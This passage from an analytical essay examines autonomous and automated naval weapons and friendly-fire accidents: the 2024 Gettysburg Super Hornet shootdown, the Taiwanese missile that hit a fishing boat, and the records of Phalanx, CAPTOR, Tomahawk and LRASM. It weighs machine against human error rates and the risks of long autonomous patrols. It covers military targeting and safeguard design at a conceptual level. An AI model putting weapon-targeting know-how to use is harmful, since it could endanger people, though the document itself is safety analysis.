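The same ratio shows why a missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy. Suppose a friendly aircraft fails to reply 5 percent of the time and an enemy missile never replies. Silence then makes the odds that a contact is hostile 20 times higher:

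1/4,000 × 1/0.05 = 1/200

A silent contact would still be 200 times as likely to be friendly as hostile. Speed and flight path can add evidence, but they wrongly suggested that the Tornado was hostile.

### The cruiser that fired on its own carrier's jets

In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at Super Hornet jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Its captain and crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that was attacking ships there. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. Nobody died or suffered a major injury, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

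The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how several problems combined on the night of the shootdown. The cruiser's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment. The crew had reduced radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems. According to The Washington Times (2025), a shift change had also just brought in operators who didn't know that the IFF was faulty.

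Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, was down for about three hours earlier that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). It came back more than two hours before the shots, and the crew wrongly believed that both Link 16 and the IFF were working properly. An obvious outage might have been safer, because the crew would have known that friendly aircraft could be missing from their displays.

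People could still talk by radio, but this did not stop the attack in time. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" on one circuit, yet the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. A person who can stop a weapon is therefore only a partial safeguard when an engagement lasts a minute or two.

The navy's investigators blamed the cruiser's captain because the information available to him, taken as a whole, didn't justify firing. But officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem existed across the fleet, which makes it a real example of the correlated failures discussed earlier. The navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis.

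The Tornado, White's F/A-18 and the Super Hornets were all on their way home. Friendly aircraft returning to a base or carrier fly towards the weapons that defend it, just as an attacker would. An armed boat could make a similar mistake about a merchant ship on a collision course, or a fishing skipper who approaches to protect his nets.

### Missiles that nobody could call back

On 1 July 2016 a petty officer on the Taiwanese patrol ship *Chin Chiang* accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missile during a drill in harbour. Taiwan's navy said he had set the system to combat mode and was working without supervision. The missile flew about 75 kilometres, and its radar seeker led it to a fishing boat. It passed through the boat without exploding, killing the skipper and injuring three crew members.

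A person caused the launch, but nobody chose the fishing boat as the target. The missile's seeker could detect a ship but could not identify it as a warship. The 1907 rule that a torpedo must become harmless after missing its target would not have prevented this, because the missile hit a vessel.

On 10 May 2020, an anti-ship missile from an Iranian frigate struck the Iranian support ship *Konarak* during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman. Iran's navy said that 19 sailors died and 15 were injured. State television reported that *Konarak* had placed a practice target and had not moved far enough away from it. The public accounts don't establish whether the missile's seeker switched from the target to the ship or whether the frigate's crew aimed at the wrong contact.

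In June 1996, also during an exercise, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* accidentally shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft with its Phalanx gun. The aircraft was towing a practice target over the Pacific, and both crew members ejected and survived. Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles. Its radar finds fast objects coming towards the ship, and in automatic mode the gun selects and fires at them without further orders. Investigators concluded that a Japanese officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range. Phalanx has no IFF, so people must keep friendly aircraft away while it is firing.

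### Weapons with a better record

Failing to fire can also be deadly. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The frigate carried a Phalanx, but the crew hadn't switched it to automatic. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile.

The rest of the Red Sea record is also mostly favourable. Air Force Times reports that by December 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, and no public account describes a hit on a US warship in that period. But some of the missiles and drones would have missed anyway, and the navy has not published how often Aegis ran in an automatic mode. The record is therefore evidence that Aegis works well with its crews, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform alone.

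Torpedoes and mines have the longest record of operating out of contact. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces this history to the Fido torpedo of May 1943, which followed the noise of German submarines with underwater microphones. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, counts it as semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the submarine. He also describes weapons that searched for their own targets.

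| Weapon | What it looks for | What keeps it within bounds | What it could mistake for a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | Fast objects approaching the ship | Very short range; the crew switches on automatic mode | Friendly aircraft |
| Fido torpedo | Submarine noise | A short run after an aircrew drops it near a submarine | A friendly submarine |
| CAPTOR mine | Submarine noise | An anchor on the deep seabed; software that ignores surface ships | A friendly submarine |
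| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | A ship's radar echo | A search area based on how far the target could have moved | Another ship |
| LRASM anti-ship missile | A ship's radar signals and heat image | A search area and a description of the target | A ship with similar signals or shape |

The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy introduced in 1979, released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine, with no person involved after activation. Its surroundings made target selection much easier. Allied submarines knew where the minefields were, and there were no civilian craft at those depths, so the mine didn't have to distinguish a warship from a ferry, which is the hardest task for a surface weapon.

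The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, from the early 1980s, began to search with its radar if it reached the target's expected position and found nothing. By then the target could have moved several miles, and other ships might be in the search area. The US Navy retired the missile without ever using it in combat, so its accident-free record is no evidence that it could identify the right ship.

Of these weapons, LRASM is the most like a jammed boat that has to find its own target. It entered service on American bombers in 2018 and can work without GPS or a data link. It detects a ship's radar, then uses an infrared camera to match the ship's appearance to stored data. In its first flight test, in 2013, it began guiding itself about halfway to the target area and hit the intended ship, one of three there.

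A missile that picked one of those three ships at random would have succeeded a third of the time, so a single test is weak evidence that the missile can identify its target. Later tests added to the evidence, including one in which bombers launched two missiles at once. Public accounts omit how many neutral ships were nearby, how closely they resembled the target and whether anyone jammed the sensors. The manufacturer claims a range of more than 200 nautical miles, a distance that would take about 20 minutes to cover at just under the speed of sound. An approval therefore has much more time to become outdated than it would during a Phalanx burst, but much less than during a week's patrol.

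Four conditions seem to explain much of the good record. The targets had distinctive signatures, such as a missile's speed or a submarine's noise. The weapon acted alone for only a short time, or sat where civilians could not go. It operated within a limited area, and people activated it when they expected a particular threat. The failures in the table's last column become much more likely when one of these conditions is missing.

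### Does a machine only have to beat people?

Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that these weapons only have to be better than the people they replace. Robert Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people had made most of the misidentifications. He suggests that better automation might have prevented the *Vincennes* disaster by helping the crew make sense of their data.

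The last point is plausible, since the correct altitude was already in the ship's computers. But people can make most of the mistakes and still have a lower error rate than the machine, if they also make most of the decisions. Suppose people make 990 targeting decisions and get 30 wrong, while a machine makes ten and gets one wrong. People make 97 percent of the mistakes, but their error rate is 3 percent and the machine's is 10 percent.

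Nobody has published the counts needed for a real comparison. Oman's air traffic centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week of July 1988. Each time a warship's crew saw one of these airliners and left it alone, they made a correct decision that accident records omit. The records also omit some harmless mistakes, such as when the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American drone in the Red Sea in February 2024 and missed with both.

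These accidents are also hard to attribute to either people or machines. Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado, but people wrote the classification criteria, trained the crew to trust them and decided to fire. In Taiwan, a person launched the missile, which then homed in on the fishing boat. Critics and supporters of automation could therefore disagree about whether to count both accidents as machine errors or human errors.

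If a boat's communications are jammed but it can safely hold fire, a low error rate would not be enough to justify letting its software fire. The software would have to do better than waiting as well as better than the *Vincennes* crew. The argument that people also make mistakes is much stronger for a close-in gun, which has only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

A fairer comparison would have officers and software judge the same reports, as suggested earlier for language models. The *Vincennes* tapes would make a good first case, though one encounter isn't enough to establish an error rate.

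### What changes with learned software and longer patrols

A neural network that learns to treat a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy will repeat the Patriot crew's mistake, however good its camera is. Designers could have the software record "no reply" as "unknown" and block an attack unless other evidence identifies the target. They should also run regular checks on the IFF, because neither the Tornado's crew nor the new watch on *Gettysburg* knew that theirs had failed.

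Accidents may be harder to learn from when a weapon relies on a neural network. In the Tornado case, people had written down the criteria, so the inquiry could identify those that were too broad and engineers could tighten them. A neural network has no written criteria to tighten. Investigators might find the image it misclassified, but retraining the network on that image would put its earlier test results in doubt.

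Longer patrols also give a weapon more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a weapon in automatic mode has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of attacking something it shouldn't. For a crew that uses that mode for 20 hours a year, the annual risk is about 0.2 percent. For a boat that spends one week in that mode, the risk is about 1.7 percent, and over 50 such weeks it rises to about 57 percent. These figures are invented and assume a constant risk, but they show why decades of brief use are weak evidence that weeks of continuous use would be safe.

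Activation by a person is also a weaker safeguard on a long patrol. A crew under attack can check that no friendly aircraft are near, switch Phalanx to automatic, and switch it off minutes later, but a commander who activates an autonomous boat before a week's patrol can't know what will be near it days later.

LOCAAS was a small US flying weapon that could travel up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched its stored signatures. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders decided not to field it, partly because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with larger areas or longer searches. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack.
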